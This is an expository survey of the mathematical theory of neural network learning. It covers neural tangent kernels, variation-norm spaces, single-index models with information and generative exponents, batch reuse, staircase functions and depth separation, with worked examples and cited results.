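With two layers, it is easy to see why the kernel settles down. Writing out the derivatives gives an average over hidden units:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_j [σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′) + a_j² σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_j·x′) x·x′].

By the law of large numbers, the randomness of the starting weights averages out. The output's derivative with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√m, so training moves each weight by only about 1/√m. That changes the output by about 1/m, but m such changes in the same direction add up to something of order 1. The network can therefore fit the data while each hidden unit stays almost as it was. For ReLU units and inputs of length 1 at an angle φ to each other, the average works out to

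K = (sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ) / 2π,

which is 1 for identical inputs and about 0.16 for perpendicular ones.

Jacot and colleagues also measured the kernel of finite four-layer ReLU networks. After 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000.

### Which functions a kernel learns cheaply

Since the linearised network is a linear model, gradient descent again reaches the exact fit with the smallest weights, here measured from their starting values. Define the kernel norm of a function g as the length of the shortest weight change v for which g(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·v at every x. The functions with a finite norm form a fixed space, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Training to convergence adds to the initial function the member of this space with the smallest norm that corrects all the errors on the training set. Averaged over random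 starts, the result is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the labels, K is now the matrix of values K(x_i, x_j), and k(x) lists the values K(x, x_i). This is the classical formula for kernel regression without regularisation.

A target function can be written as Σ c_i e_i, where the e_i are eigenfunctions of the kernel with eigenvalues λ_i. Its squared norm is Σ c_i²/λ_i, and its error along e_i on the training inputs shrinks as exp(−λ_i t) over training time t. Eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues therefore have small norms, and the network learns them first. For 512 MNIST handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant function, so a very wide network would learn the average label about 42 times as fast as the next pattern.

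When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs. By symmetry, its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. Harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue. On a circle, the harmonics of degree k are waves that repeat k times, and for ReLU units with biases the eigenvalue falls roughly as 1/k². A wave with ten times the frequency therefore takes about a hundred times as long to learn.

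When the dimension d is large, the number of harmonics matters more. There are about d^k/k! independent harmonics of degree k. The eigenvalues, counted once for each harmonic, sum to K(x, x), which is 1 for the kernel above. The eigenvalue for degree k is therefore at most about k!/d^k, and a degree-k harmonic of typical size 1 has a squared norm of at least about d^k/k!.

The number of examples needed grows in the same way. Whatever the labels are, the kernel's fit is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, x_1), …, K(x, x_n), so it lies in an n-dimensional space that depends only on the inputs. Suppose the target is a degree-k harmonic chosen at random from N independent ones. On average, an n-dimensional space contains at most a fraction n/N of the target's squared size, and the rest remains as error. Halving the error therefore takes at least N/2 examples, or about d^k/(2·k!).

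Up to a constant, d^k examples are also enough. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites Cao and Gu's bound of order √(yᵀK⁻¹y / n) on the test error of a wide network of fixed depth. Here yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the smallest-norm function that fits the data, so it cannot exceed the squared norm of the target. For fixed k and large d, the target's squared norm is of order d^k whenever the eigenvalue for degree k is close to its maximum. ReLU units without biases are an exception for odd degrees above one. Each of their features is a linear function plus an even function, so no combination of them contains a cubic part.

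With d = 100, there are 100 linear harmonics, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 172,000 cubic ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which gives about 4.7 million quadratic harmonics, but the dataset has only 50,000 training images. If photographs were spread evenly over a sphere, a kernel of this kind could not learn a typical quadratic function of the pixels, let alone recognise objects. Real photographs are spread far less evenly, and the kernel can also reflect the network's architecture. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) finds that infinitely wide convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, can overcome the curse of dimensionality when the target is local, meaning that it depends on small patches of the input.

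### How close real networks come to the kernel regime

If the kernel fully described a trained network, the two would be equally accurate. In 2019, Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and used it to classify about 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The corresponding finite network, without batch normalisation and similar aids, was about 6 percentage points more accurate.

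A comment on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a different comparison between finite networks trained with SGD and the exact solutions of their own linearised versions. The linearised versions were less accurate by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but did not close it. These figures are second-hand and may be imprecise, but they suggest that the kernel falls further behind the network as the task gets harder, so good agreement on MNIST is weak evidence about larger problems.

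The post attributes the gap to a lack of feature learning. In the kernel limit, a hidden unit computes the same function after training as before, so a unit that detects cars after training would have to detect them at random initialization. One commenter objected that combinations of many units might change even if no single unit does. The author agreed that some do but argued that almost all do not. The author's better argument concerns transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related task from fewer examples. Because the kernel stays the same, training on the first task can only change the function from which the second task starts, and cannot make any function easier to learn.

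A network can be large without being in the kernel regime. According to the post, the kernel becomes fixed only when the ratio of depth to width goes to zero, and engineers usually increase both. The regime also depends on the scale of the weights. Greg Yang derived an infinite-width limit with a different scaling, in which the hidden features change during training. This limit outperformed both the kernel and finite networks, according to the post, but it took so much computation that the experiments were confined to networks with very few layers or linear activations. Jacot and colleagues' theorem also holds the training set fixed while the width grows, so it gives no guarantee for a network trained on far more examples than it has hidden units.

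### Networks with small weights

The second setting lets the hidden units move freely and limits the size of the weights instead. Consider a two-layer ReLU network

f(x) = Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j) + c,

trained with a penalty of ½ Σ_j (a_j² + ‖w_j‖²). This is ordinary weight decay, except that it leaves the biases free. A ReLU unit computes the same function if one multiplies w_j and b_j by a positive constant and divides a_j by it. For example, a unit with a_j = 8 and ‖w_j‖ = 2 has a penalty of 34, but rescaling it so that both are 4 reduces the penalty to 16. In general the lowest penalty is |a_j|·‖w_j‖. One can therefore set every ‖w_j‖ to 1 and penalise Σ|a_j|, the total absolute weight in the output layer.

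Allowing infinitely many units turns the sum into an integral,

f(x) = ∫ ReLU(w·x + b) dμ(w, b) + c,

where μ gives each possible unit a positive or negative output weight. The variation norm of f is the smallest total absolute weight of any μ that produces f. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, point out that the infinite width is harmless. With n data points, some best fit uses at most n + 1 units, so a finite network of that width has the same optimum.

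Andrew Barron proved the founding theorem of this approach in 1993, for sigmoidal units. Let f̂ be the Fourier transform of f, which describes f as a sum of waves with frequencies ω, and define

C = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω.

For every m, some two-layer network with m units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/m on a ball of radius r. The dimension d does not appear in this rate, whereas in the bound of DeVore and colleagues for general smooth functions, the number of parameters required grows exponentially with d.

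The proof uses random sampling, and it carries over to the variation norm. If f has variation norm C, then up to a constant f is the average of functions ±C·ReLU(w·x + b) over some probability distribution on units. If we draw m of these functions independently and average them, the result has the right expected value at every x and variance at most C²B²/m, where B is the largest output of any unit on the data. At least one draw must have a mean squared error no larger than the expected error, so some network with m units meets this bound. With B = 1 and C = 10, 10,000 units are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, regardless of the input dimension.

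C can still depend on the dimension. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) shows that bounded derivatives up to order (d + 3)/2 guarantee a finite variation norm for ReLU units. For d = 100, that means 52 derivatives. The theorem replaces one strong condition on the target with another, and it helps only if real targets have small norms for some reason other than extreme smoothness.

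Barron's C and the variation norm are related but not equal. Savarese and colleagues explain that C bounds only the output weights of a sigmoidal network, while the hidden weights grow without limit as the approximation improves. Even for the output weights, C is only an upper bound, whereas the variation norm for ReLU units is exact because it is defined as the minimum.

### One input

With a single input, Savarese and colleagues found a formula for the variation norm:

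max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The first term is the total amount by which the slope changes. A ReLU unit is flat on one side of its kink and has a constant slope on the other, so its second derivative is zero except at the kink. The network's second derivative at any point is therefore the total output weight of the units with a kink there, and the total absolute weight is at least ∫|f″|. The only remaining choice is whether each unit slopes to the left or right of its kink, which affects only the linear part of the function. The second term covers cases where the linear part is large. For example, f(x) = x has no kinks, but its norm is 2 because a ReLU network has to represent it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

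Take a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. As a network it is

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

The tent's slope changes by 1, then by −2, then by 1, so ∫|f″| = 4. The slopes at both ends are zero, so the norm is also 4. A tent of the same height but a hundredth of the width has slopes of ±100 and a norm of 400. The norm does not depend on how many kinks a function has. A curve that bends gradually from slope 0 to slope 1 has the same norm as a function that makes the same change at a single kink.

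Different functions can fit the same data with the smallest possible norm. Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, and a norm of 2. The single unit 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) also passes through all four points and has a norm of 2. So does the function that is flat up to x = 1, follows the parabola (x − 1)² up to x = 2, and is straight after that. All three have the smallest possible norm, but their values at x = 1.5 are 0.5, 0 and 0.25.

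Savarese and colleagues proved that joining the points with straight lines, with suitable end slopes, always gives a minimum-norm fit. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units to fit the same ten points under slight weight decay. Both reached the theoretical minimum norm of 4.35 but learned different functions, so the minimum-norm fit was not unique. Networks with two to four hidden layers also found functions that minimise the two-layer norm in this example, though Savarese and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

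A kernel behaves differently even with one input. Suppose the kinks stay where they are, spread evenly along the axis, and training adjusts only the output weights, starting from zero. Gradient descent then finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights, so up to the linear part the norm measures ∫ f″(x)² dx. If the slope changes steadily by 1 over a distance h, then f″ = 1/h there, which adds 1/h to the integral. A sharp kink therefore has an infinite norm, although its variation norm is only 1. The kernel's fit is unique and is a smooth curve, the cubic spline. For the four points above, it predicts 0.35 at x = 1.5.

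### Many inputs

In more than one dimension, a ReLU unit bends along a line, plane or hyperplane, and the norm has to measure how much a function bends across each of them. Savarese and colleagues rejected the obvious generalisation, which integrates the absolute curvature of f over the whole space, because they found a bump for which this integral, suitably normalised, is zero. The bump is built from ReLU units with non-zero total weight.

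Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the correct expression using the Radon transform, the tool that reconstructs images in CT scanners. For each hyperplane w·x = b, the Radon transform Rf(w, b) is the integral of f over that hyperplane. The norm is then, up to a constant,

∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(w, b) / ∂b^(d+1)| dw db.

When d = 1, a hyperplane is a single point and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|. The formula is rigorous for smooth functions in odd dimensions, and Ongie and colleagues use a duality argument to extend the definition to all functions. They leave the linear part of the network unpenalised, which removes the need for a second term.

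Their formula settles several cases:

- Any function whose derivatives up to order d + 1 are all integrable has a finite norm.
- A smooth round bump of fixed height and radius ε can have a norm that grows only as 1/ε, as for the tent.
- In two or more dimensions, a piecewise-linear function that is zero outside a bounded region generally has an infinite norm.

The last result is unexpected because the one-dimensional tent needs only small weights. The edges of a pyramid on a flat floor end, but the bend of a ReLU unit extends forever, so a two-layer network has to cancel the unwanted bends. This takes more and more weight as the approximation improves. A three-layer network can represent such a function with small weights. Ongie and colleagues also prove that no kernel norm equals this norm, so learning with small weights is not equivalent to a kernel method.

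Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak then connected this norm to the theory of splines. They proved that if one minimises the fitting error plus a Radon-based norm of this kind over the whole function space, some solution is a two-layer ReLU network with no more hidden units than data points. Ridge functions, which vary in only one direction, are thus the building blocks, as straight-line segments are with one input. *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation* (2024) extends this by replacing the fixed ReLU with a smooth one-dimensional function learned from the data separately for each direction.

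### A target with one hidden direction

The two spaces differ most on targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, such as the single-index model f(x) = g(w·x). In the variation space, a network can put all its output weight on units that point along w, so the norm of f is that of the one-dimensional function g, regardless of the dimension of x. In the kernel space, the features cover all directions in fixed proportions, and concentrating the weight on one direction makes the squared weights grow without bound. The table lists Bach's results for ReLU units, comparing the variation space with the kernel space of a network that trains only its output layer. The first two rows give norms on the unit sphere, and the others give upper bounds on the error with n examples, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. A Lipschitz function has a bounded slope.

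| Target | Variation space | Kernel space |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function with ‖w‖ = 1 | norm at most 2 | norm of order √d |
| Single ReLU unit | norm at most 1 | infinite norm |
| Lipschitz function of one direction | √d · n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Lipschitz function of s directions | √d · n^(−1/(s+3)) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Any Lipschitz function | n^(−1/(d+3)) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |

When the target depends on only one direction of the input, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples in the variation space. In the kernel space it takes 2^(d+3) times as many, which is over eight million times as many for d = 20. The variation space offers no advantage when the target has no structure.

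The table gives upper bounds, so the kernel could in principle do better, but the earlier count of harmonics rules out much improvement for any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs. Rotating the target doesn't change such a kernel's average error, so it needs on the order of d^k examples to learn a degree-k harmonic, even one that varies along a single direction.

### Finding the minimum-norm fit

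Bach's bounds for the variation space assume that the learner actually finds the best fit with a given norm. In terms of μ the problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima, but μ ranges over infinitely many possible units. A standard method, the conditional gradient algorithm, builds the fit one unit at a time. At each step it looks for the unit whose output correlates most strongly with the remaining errors r_i, that is, the one that maximises

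|Σ_i r_i ReLU(w·x_i + b)|

among units of a fixed size, and mixes it into the current fit. For squared loss, after t steps the loss is within order C²/t of the lowest possible for norm C.

The difficult step is finding the next unit, which is NP-hard for ReLU units even if one accepts a unit that is only within a constant factor of the best. Drawing a large pool of random units in advance and penalising Σ|a_j| avoids the search, but the pool generally has to be exponentially large in d. Bach also tried replacing the search with easier convex problems, but the resulting polynomial-time methods needed exponentially many examples. He left open whether any efficient algorithm can match his bounds. The hardness of the search does not settle this, because a learner might avoid the search.

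A modest variation norm does not guarantee that gradient-based methods can learn a function, as Shamir's periodic targets show. One such target is cos(a·w·x), with ‖w‖ = 1 and Gaussian inputs, so w·x almost always lies between −5 and 5. On that interval, ∫|f″| is about 6.4a² for f(t) = cos(at). With a = √d, the variation norm is only about 6.4d, and by Bach's bounds a polynomial number of examples would be enough for a minimum-norm fit to predict well. But the gradient hardly depends on w, so it gives gradient descent almost no information about which direction the units' weights should take.

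## What gradient descent learns with two layers

Gradient descent fails to learn Shamir's rapidly oscillating cosines, but it can learn many other single-index targets g(v·x). Whether training turns the hidden units towards the direction v depends on the shape of g. The sharpest results assume that the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, so z = v·x is a standard Gaussian variable.

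### How a hidden unit finds the direction

Suppose a single hidden unit has weight vector w, and both v and w have length 1. Their overlap, m = w·v, is 1 when the unit points along v and 0 when it is perpendicular to v. Two random directions are nearly perpendicular when the dimension d is high, so a random start gives an overlap of magnitude about 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000.

How fast the overlap grows depends on how g breaks down into Hermite polynomials. The first four, up to scaling, are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. They do for a Gaussian variable what waves do on a circle: any g with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them, and no two of them are correlated. Let h_j be the polynomial of degree j, scaled so that its mean square is 1. Then

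E[h_j(w·x) h_j(v·x)] = m^j,

and polynomials of different degrees give zero. Suppose the unit already computes the right function g and only its direction is wrong. If g = Σ c_j h_j, the average squared error is

E[(g(w·x) − g(v·x))²] = 2 Σ_j c_j² (1 − m^j).

The information exponent k is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 for which c_j is not zero. When the overlap m is small, the term with m^k dominates, so the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(k−1). This slope does not depend on m when k = 1, but when k = 3 it is proportional to m², which is about 1/d at a random start.

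Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out what this costs when SGD uses each example once. Up to logarithmic factors, the unit needs

- about d examples if k = 1,
- about d log d if k = 2,
- about d^(k−1) if k is 3 or more.

They also proved that substantially fewer examples are not enough.

A rough calculation gives the last figure. Suppose one step raises m by about (δ/d)·m^(k−1), where δ sets the step size. Starting from m = 1/√d, doubling m takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps. Each example also pushes m up or down at random by about δ/d, and over T steps these pushes add up to about δ√T/d. That sum must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d, or the noise will hide the signal, so δ can be at most √(d/T). Setting T = d^(k/2)/δ and using the largest allowed δ gives T = d^(k−1). When k is 3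 or more, later doublings are faster, so the first one takes most of the steps. When k = 2, there are about log d doublings, and each takes equally long.

Once the overlap is no longer tiny, the remaining improvement takes about d examples for any k. For k ≥ 2, gradient descent therefore uses nearly all of the data in the initial search. In simulations with d = 3,000 and the target z³ − 3z, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples for random starts, and most of each run passed before the overlap became visible. When they started from an overlap of 0.5, the unit converged rapidly in runs of 1.5 million examples.

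The theorem covers a single unit whose activation function is g and whose overlap starts positive. If k is odd and the overlap starts negative, training pushes it back towards zero. The same can happen when the activation function differs from g and their Hermite coefficients have opposite signs. In a network with many random units, some start with an overlap of the right sign, but proofs for such networks need further conditions on the activation function.

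### A cubic target

Similar-looking functions can have very different information exponents. The target z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it contains a linear part and has k = 1. Removing that part leaves z³ − 3z, which has k = 3. At d = 1,000, one pass of SGD needs on the order of a thousand examples for z³ and a million for z³ − 3z. A kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs needs about d³/6, or 170 million, examples to learn the cubic part of either target.

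For y = z³ − 3z, the correlation between the label and z vanishes, because E[yz] = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. Written as z(z² − 3), the label has the opposite sign to z when |z| is below √3 and the same sign when |z| is above it. The two contributions cancel exactly. But they come from labels of very different sizes. As long as |z| is at most 2, the label stays between −2 and 2, while at z = 3 it is already 18. Cubing the labels gives more weight to the large ones and upsets the balance:

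E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

A learner that fits y³ instead of y can therefore detect the direction v at first order by averaging y³x over the examples. This average points along v, apart from noise.

Cubing the labels is inefficient because y³ varies so much that the noise falls to the level of the signal only after about 110d examples. Discarding every label between −2 and 2 and keeping only the signs of the others works much better. Labels outside that range occur only when |z| > 2, which happens in about 4.6% of examples, and they always have the same sign as z. If we average x times the sign of the label over these examples, the noise falls to the level of the signal after about 4d examples, including the discarded ones, or 4,000 at d = 1,000.

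### The generative exponent

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues define the generative exponent k* in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) to measure how far such tricks can go. It is the lowest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels with any function whose output has finite variance. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree j for which the average of h_j(z) over inputs with the same label is nonzero for at least some labels.

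Polynomials have a low generative exponent regardless of their degree. It is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. An even target can't have an exponent below 2 because z and −z always have the same label, so no function of the label can be correlated with z.

Some other functions stay hard to learn under every transformation of the label. The standard example, y = z²e^(−z²), has a generative exponent of 4. Almost every label corresponds to two possible values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, their probabilities are inversely proportional to their distances from 1, so z² − 1 averages exactly 0. This rules out degree 2, and the function's evenness rules out degrees 1 and 3.

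Damian and colleagues proved that an efficient statistical query learner needs about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is above 2. They also gave an algorithm that matches this bound. It applies the best transformation to the labels, builds a matrix from the transformed labels and Hermite polynomials of the inputs, and uses the matrix's leading eigenvector as a first guess at v. For z²e^(−z²), the algorithm needs about d² examples, while an exhaustive search over directions would need only about d. A second lower bound of the same size covers all polynomial-time algorithms but depends on an unproved conjecture about low-degree polynomials.

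Smoothness does not prevent the problem, since Damian and colleagues constructed smooth, bounded targets with every possible generative exponent. Lattice-based algorithms can learn some noiseless periodic targets from fewer examples than the lower bound, because they exploit the exact arithmetic of the labels. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can open a large gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can find, even when the generative exponent looks favourable.

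### Using the same examples twice

Practitioners don't usually cube the labels before training a network. When every gradient comes from fresh examples, gradient descent on squared loss acts as a correlational statistical query learner, so it seems unable to cube them itself. This argument doesn't cover training that reuses examples.

Suppose a unit with activation function σ takes two steps on the same example (x, y), and keep only the part of the gradient that contains the label. After the first step, w₁ = w₀ + η y σ′(w₀·x) x, so the unit's input on this example is

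w₁·x = w₀·x + η y σ′(w₀·x) ‖x‖².

The second step adds η y σ′(w₁·x) x. The label now appears both in front of σ′ and inside it, through w₁, so expanding σ′ gives terms in y, y², y³ and higher powers. The y³ term has the third derivative of σ as a factor. Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size η of about 1/d is large enough for these terms to matter. In a batch of n examples, each example contributes 1/n of the first step, so the effect remains if n is about d and the step is correspondingly larger. If the second step uses fresh examples, the effect disappears because w₁ does not depend on their labels.

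Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on one batch of order d examples can produce an overlap with the direction that does not shrink as d grows, provided that some polynomial F makes E[F(y)z] non-zero. If no analytic function F does, no fixed number of steps is enough. They also simulated a single ReLU unit with 15,000 examples and d = 5,000. On z³ − 3z, the unit acquired a clear overlap in two steps when the batch was reused, but learned nothing when each batch was new. On the even target z⁴ − 6z² + 3, it failed with both reused and new batches. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, so it does not cover this ReLU unit.

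A network can have a clear overlap and still predict poorly. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) analyzes training to the end. The network learns any single-index polynomial from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree. This includes polynomials that are even functions, for which the overlap grows exponentially over about d log d steps. A general target needs d^(k*−1) examples, or d if that is larger.

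The proof uses layerwise training. With very small output weights, the hidden units barely affect one another, so Lee and colleagues can follow each one separately. The algorithm takes two steps on each batch, then moves the weights part of the way back to where they were before the two steps, which reduces noise, and draws a new batch. When enough units point along v, it freezes them and fits the output weights, which is a convex problem. The proof also uses unusual activation functions. Each unit has its own random combination of Hermite polynomials, so that a fixed fraction of the units have coefficients with the right signs.

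Simpler training seems to work too. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on z³ − 3z. After 16,384 steps on one fixed batch of roughly d examples, it reached a low test error. One-pass SGD in batches of 8 did not find the direction even with on the order of d² examples. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports a similar benefit from ordinary training over several epochs, where each example is reused only after the network has trained on all the others.

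The table compares the requirements for learning five targets, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for the algorithm of Damian and colleagues, which is not a neural network.

| Target | k | One pass of SGD | k* | SGD with reused batches | Best efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | d | 1 | d | d |
| z² | 2 | d | 2 | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 | d | d |
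| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 2 | d | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | d³ | 4 | d³ | d² |

### Several directions and the staircase

When a target depends on several directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Suppose the inputs are d independent random bits, each −1 or +1, and compare

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with x₁x₂x₃ alone.

Both depend on the same three bits and have degree 3, so learning either one completely costs a kernel about d³/6 examples.

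For gradient descent they are very different. The signal that moves a unit's weight on bit j is E[y x_j σ′(w·x)]. While the weights are small,

σ′(w·x) ≈ σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w·x) + ½σ‴(0)(w·x)².

For the sum, the constant term gives E[y x₁] = 1, so the weight on x₁ starts growing immediately. Once w₁ is no longer small, the linear term adds w₁E[y x₁x₂] = w₁ to the signal for x₂, so the weight on x₂ grows too. The quadratic term then does the same for x₃. For the product alone, the first two terms contribute nothing. The weight on x₁ can grow only through the product w₂w₃, which is about 1/d at a random start, and the other two weights face the same limit. This is the same difficulty as for z³ − 3z, where the slope was proportional to m².

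*The merged-staircase property* (2022) turns this into a general condition. Every function of a few bits is a sum of products of bits. Such a function has the merged-staircase property if you can order the products so that each contains at most one bit that is not in an earlier product. For very wide two-layer networks trained with one pass of SGD, the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning the function from about d examples.

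Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to functions that lack the property. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term introduces, when the terms are added in the order that makes this number smallest. The sum above has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2 and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. They conjectured that one-pass SGD takes time of about d^max(Leap, 2). Processing an example takes about d operations per hidden unit, so at d = 1,000 the sum would need on the order of a thousand examples and the product alone a million. They proved a version for a class of functions on Gaussian inputs, where Hermite polynomials replace the products of bits, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs.

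In their analysis, training moves from one saddle point to another. If a network learns the sum this way, its squared error starts near 3 and drops to about 2, then 1, then 0 as the network learns each of the three terms, with a plateau before each drop.

Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that reusing batches could reduce the number of examples only to about d^(Leap/2). Dandi, Troiani and colleagues and Lee and colleagues disproved this. They showed that with reused batches, a network on Gaussian inputs can learn many targets from about d examples, whatever their leap. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) reports that for multi-index targets with a fixed number of directions, small modifications of SGD reach the lower bound for statistical query learners, which is essentially optimal up to logarithmic factors. One, the extra-gradient method, takes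 a trial step and uses the gradient at the end of it to compute the actual step. The paper concludes that these targets are of little use for showing what depth adds, because two-layer networks learn them so efficiently.

Reusing data helps much less with parities. If a label y is always −1 or +1, any function of it has the form a + by, so transforming it adds no information. On Gaussian inputs, the product y = x₁x₂x₃ can be any real number, and squaring it helps because y² correlates with x₁² − 1, as E[y²(x₁² − 1)] = 3 − 1 = 2 shows. The same formula is much harder to learn on bits than on Gaussian numbers.

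### How much depends on the inputs

High exponents come from exact cancellations, which a small change in the inputs can remove. If the variance of z is 1.1 instead of 1, the correlation E[yz] for z³ − 3z is 3 × 1.21 − 3 × 1.1 = 0.33 instead of zero. If each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, its mean is 0.5, and the covariance of x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ is 0.5² × (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.19. Each relevant bit then correlates with the output on its own. A slight bias helps less. With a mean of 0.1, the covariance is about 0.01, and distinguishing it from noise takes more than 10,000 examples.

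So the exponents are probably a poor guide to how hard a given function is to learn from photographs or text, where no one expects the features to be independent and perfectly balanced. They are more useful for showing which mechanisms gradient descent can use.

*Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies inputs with strongly correlated features. Its model has N hidden bits, s₁ to s_N, and d observed features that form N clusters. Each feature in cluster i is a noisy copy of s_i, equal to s_i times a random number with its own mean. The label is an arbitrary function of the hidden bits. N stays fixed while d grows, as when one keeps adding measurements of the same few causes.

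They prove a bound on the number of examples a two-layer network needs, which grows only as log² d for fixed N and a fixed target error. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the bound by about four. Training again goes layer by layer, with a single gradient step on the hidden layer and then ordinary SGD on the output layer.

The correlations help by removing the slow search. With independent bits, a random unit depends on each relevant bit only through one weight of about 1/√d. With clusters, it adds up the contributions of all the copies of s_i, typically about d/N of them, so its dependence on s_i does not shrink as d grows. One gradient step then turns each unit towards a random mixture of the cluster directions, which makes its input close to a weighted sum of the hidden bits. Because the weights are random, different settings of the bits almost always give different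 sums, and the output layer can assign each sum its correct label.

The theorem requires every cluster to carry at least a fixed share of the total signal, and the total signal to be comparable with the noise. The activation function must be a polynomial of degree at least 2^N. For clusters of equal size whose features are copies of the hidden bit with random flips, Cornacchia and Massoulié also have a result for ReLU units that holds for much weaker signals.

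In the experiments, ordinary SGD trained both layers together. The target was the parity of three hidden bits, and each feature was a copy of one hidden bit with a 20% chance of being flipped. A ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units needed about the same number of examples for any sufficiently large number of features. With 300 features, there are 100 copies of each hidden bit. If the bits are ±1, the sum of these copies averages 60 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 8, so it practically never has the wrong sign. The number of examples needed rose as the chance of a flip approached 50%.

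Cornacchia and Massoulié also tested the idea on one real dataset, which records the activity of about 10,500 genes in about 12,000 blood cells. Groups of genes become more or less active together, and the correlations between genes form visible blocks. They trained a ReLU network with 128 hidden units to sort the cells into three types, using only the d genes whose activity varied most. The curves of accuracy against the number of training cells were nearly the same from d = 200 upwards.

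This supports the claim that redundant features need not make learning harder. It is weaker evidence that networks find complicated functions of hidden causes in real data. The three cell types are already well separated in a two-dimensional plot of the gene data, so the task may not require learning a function as difficult as a parity.

The number of hidden bits also has to be small, because the output layer has to store a value for each of the 2^N settings of the N hidden bits. The construction therefore uses about 2^N hidden units, or more than a million for N = 20. Cornacchia and Massoulié leave open whether an additional layer could reduce this number to a polynomial in N.

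## What a third layer adds

A two-layer network can only add up functions that each vary along one direction of the input. A third layer lets the network first compute an intermediate quantity, such as the squared length of the input, and then apply another function to it. For some targets this saves an exponential number of hidden units. But networks trained by gradient descent don't automatically benefit, and theorists have proved a benefit for only a few families of targets.

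### Functions that two layers cannot represent compactly

In 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir constructed a function of d variables that three-layer networks can approximate with polynomially many units, while two-layer networks need exponentially many even to get the error below a fixed constant. The function depends only on the length of the input. In a three-layer network, a few ReLU units in the first hidden layer approximate each x_i², the weighted sums between the layers add these up to ‖x‖², and the second hidden layer approximates a one-dimensional function of the total. A two-layer network has to build the same function from a single weighted sum of units, each of which varies along only one direction in the input space.

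Daniely proved a similar result in 2017 for inputs that consist of two unit vectors u and v in d dimensions. His target is a function of u·v that low-degree polynomials approximate badly. According to *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024), which builds on his theorem, a two-layer ReLU network with weights no larger than 2^d needs at least 2^(c·d·log d) units, for some constant c > 0, to bring the root-mean-square error below 0.0001. A three-layer network gets within ε everywhere with a number of units polynomial in d and 1/ε. Its construction is nearly the same as for ‖x‖², because 4u_iv_i = (u_i + v_i)² − (u_i − v_i)².

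### Targets too deep to learn

These theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that if shallow networks approximate a target too poorly, gradient descent cannot learn it with a deep network either.

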